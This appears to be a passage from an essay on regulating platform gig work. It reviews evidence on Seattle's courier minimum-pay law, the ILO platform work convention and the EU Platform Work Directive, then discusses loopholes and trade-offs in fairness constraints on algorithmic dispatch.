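An and colleagues compared couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with couriers elsewhere in Washington State, using records from Gridwise, which collects data on gig work. The records covered about 2.8 million deliveries by nearly 6,000 workers, according to Hoodline's *Seattle's Big Delivery Pay Hike Vanishes Before Drivers See It* (2026). The apps' average payment per delivery rose from about $5 to more than $12, but lower tips cancelled over a third of the increase. Several apps had added a fee of about $5 to each order,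 and Uber Eats stopped letting customers in Seattle tip at checkout. From the second month, the most active couriers completed fewer deliveries, and their monthly earnings were no higher than they would have been without the law.

For example, a courier who made 100 deliveries, each paying $5 plus a $6 tip, would earn $1,100. If the pay per delivery rose to $12 and the tip fell to $3.50, the courier would earn about the same from 71 deliveries.

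Couriers earned the same from fewer deliveries, which would be an improvement if it gave them more free time, but the researchers found no sign that they worked fewer hours. Couriers waited longer between deliveries and drove further to the next one at their own expense. *Seattle passed a law to pay gig workers more and it backfired* (Garin, Kovak and An, 2026) presents the findings to general readers. Its headline is a little too strong, since monthly earnings didn't fall.

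The likely explanation is that anyone can sign up, so better pay attracts more couriers to share the work, much as happened with American Uber drivers after fare rises. Newcomers made up a growing share of Seattle's couriers after the law took effect. Employers can also adjust. An and colleagues describe an experiment by John Horton in which an online labour market randomly assigned minimum hourly wages to some job postings. Employers chose workers more selectively, and shorter hours per task cancelled most of the rise in hourly pay.

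*Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (Seattle Office of Labor Standards, 2026) presents a more favourable picture, using the five largest apps' own records from January 2024 to June 2025. After expenses but before tips, couriers earned an average of $15.98 per hour online. The report compares this with an outside estimate of as little as $3.17 before the law. The two figures come from different data, and leaving out tips exaggerates the gain, because tips fell from as much as 49% of couriers' earnings to about 14%. The city had no records of its own from before the law, and the report does not claim that the law caused the increase.

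The city's report criticises studies that use earnings-tracker data for including too many very active couriers. The criticism is fair if the question is how the average courier fared, but very active couriers depend most on the work and were presumably the main people the law was meant to help.

The city's figures are also broadly consistent with more couriers sharing the work. Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, weekly deliveries rose by 3.2% and active courier accounts by 12.9%, so deliveries per account fell by almost 9%. But the number of individual couriers active in a quarter rose by only 2.8%, so part of the fall may come from couriers using more apps or working more weeks.

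### Explanations, reviews and appeals

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, adopted Convention No. 193, the first treaty to set binding global standards for platform work. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that it requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms them, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, and for a review with appropriate human involvement. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, not counting tips, but governments only have to consider a minimum for self-employed workers.

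The vote on the treaty was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and the UK abstained. During the negotiations, employers' representatives and a few governments had argued for less prescriptive rules. The conference ran out of time to finish a separate document with detailed guidance. Once in force, the treaty will bind only the countries that ratify it (Wolters Kluwer, *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*).

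The EU Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives workers similar rights to information and human review. According to Human Rights Watch, the directive also bans firing by algorithm and requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect personal data while workers are off duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025).

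The Directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that automated monitoring and decisions can be part of the evidence for control. For existing contracts, the presumption applies only from 2 December 2026.

This presumption drew the strongest opposition. A compromise text failed when France voted against it and Germany, Greece and Estonia abstained, according to Eunews. Estonia and Greece changed their votes in March 2024 (Cazenave, 2024, *EU countries adopt platform work directive*). Lawyers for employers, writing in Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, fear many claims from self-employed workers and complain that national definitions are uncertain. A platform that loses such claims may owe holiday pay, social security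 contributions and tax for a large workforce.

Most EU governments missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the platform work directive into national law. No country had fully done so by 27 October, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026). By late November, Human Rights Watch counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) adds Lithuania, making four of the 27 member states by the deadline. 444 notes that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive, so the count also depends on what qualifies as compliance.

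Neither the treaty nor the Directive has produced any evidence of outcomes yet. Because of the delays, researchers may eventually be able to compare workers in countries that acted early with workers in countries that acted late. They would need to measure more than the number of successful appeals. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 couriers, 200 of them by mistake. If 30% of those 200 appeal and reviewers correct half of the mistakes they see, 30 couriers get their accounts back while the other 170 remain wrongly suspended.

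Reviews may also do little for driver B, who loses income through thousands of small dispatch decisions. Consultation could be more useful, because drivers' representatives could object to a dispatch rule before it takes effect. They would still need to understand the rule and have enough influence to change it.

### Loopholes, small groups and reluctant companies

A company can satisfy a constraint without serving its purpose. If driver B is entitled to three of the ten trips, the platform could assign B the three cheapest, so that B earns £12 from three £4 fares while A earns £105 from seven £15 fares. Guaranteeing income would close that loophole, but the platform could then let fewer drivers log in. Regulators need to keep checking the outcome they care about, such as monthly income, as well as the quantity in the rule.

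Constraints that protect groups can miss people in small groups. Under LinkedIn's rule, a group that makes up 3% of qualified candidates has no guaranteed place in the first 33 results, because 3% of 33 is 0.99 and the rule rounds down. Dividing people by age as well as gender makes the groups smaller. LinkedIn's simple method can also fail to meet the minimums when there are four or more groups, though Geyik and colleagues describe another method that always meets them. Both methods require the company to know each person's group, which some people would rather not disclose.

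LinkedIn had a commercial reason to act, since its customers wanted to find diverse candidates and it lost almost nothing by making the change. Other companies may resist even a small loss. The new dispatch model that DiDi tested raised completed trips by 0.33%. An engineer who proposed giving up 1.6% for the sake of driver B would be proposing a loss about five times as large as that gain. Social media companies face a similar choice about less hostile feeds, which researchers had to test with browser extensions.

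Some values are also hard to express as a number. The New York trial defined a high-performing school by its graduation rate, its pupils' readiness for college or work, and its safety rating. In a survey after the trial, families who ignored a recommendation most often said that the programme didn't match their child's interests. The researchers accept that a place at a recommended programme doesn't necessarily make a pupil better off.

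Long-term stability is perhaps the hardest value to test. LinkedIn's trial lasted three weeks, the New York trial covered one admissions season, and the Seattle study's data end about six months after the law took effect. Suppose driver B will quit without the guarantee of three trips, and driver A is unavailable for one batch in 20. The guarantee reduces completed trips by about 0.14 per batch on average. But if B quits, the platform loses the nine trips B would have completed each time A is away, an average of 0.45 per batch. The guarantee therefore benefits even a company that cares only about completions, but a two-week trial would probably not show this, because B is unlikely to quit so soon.
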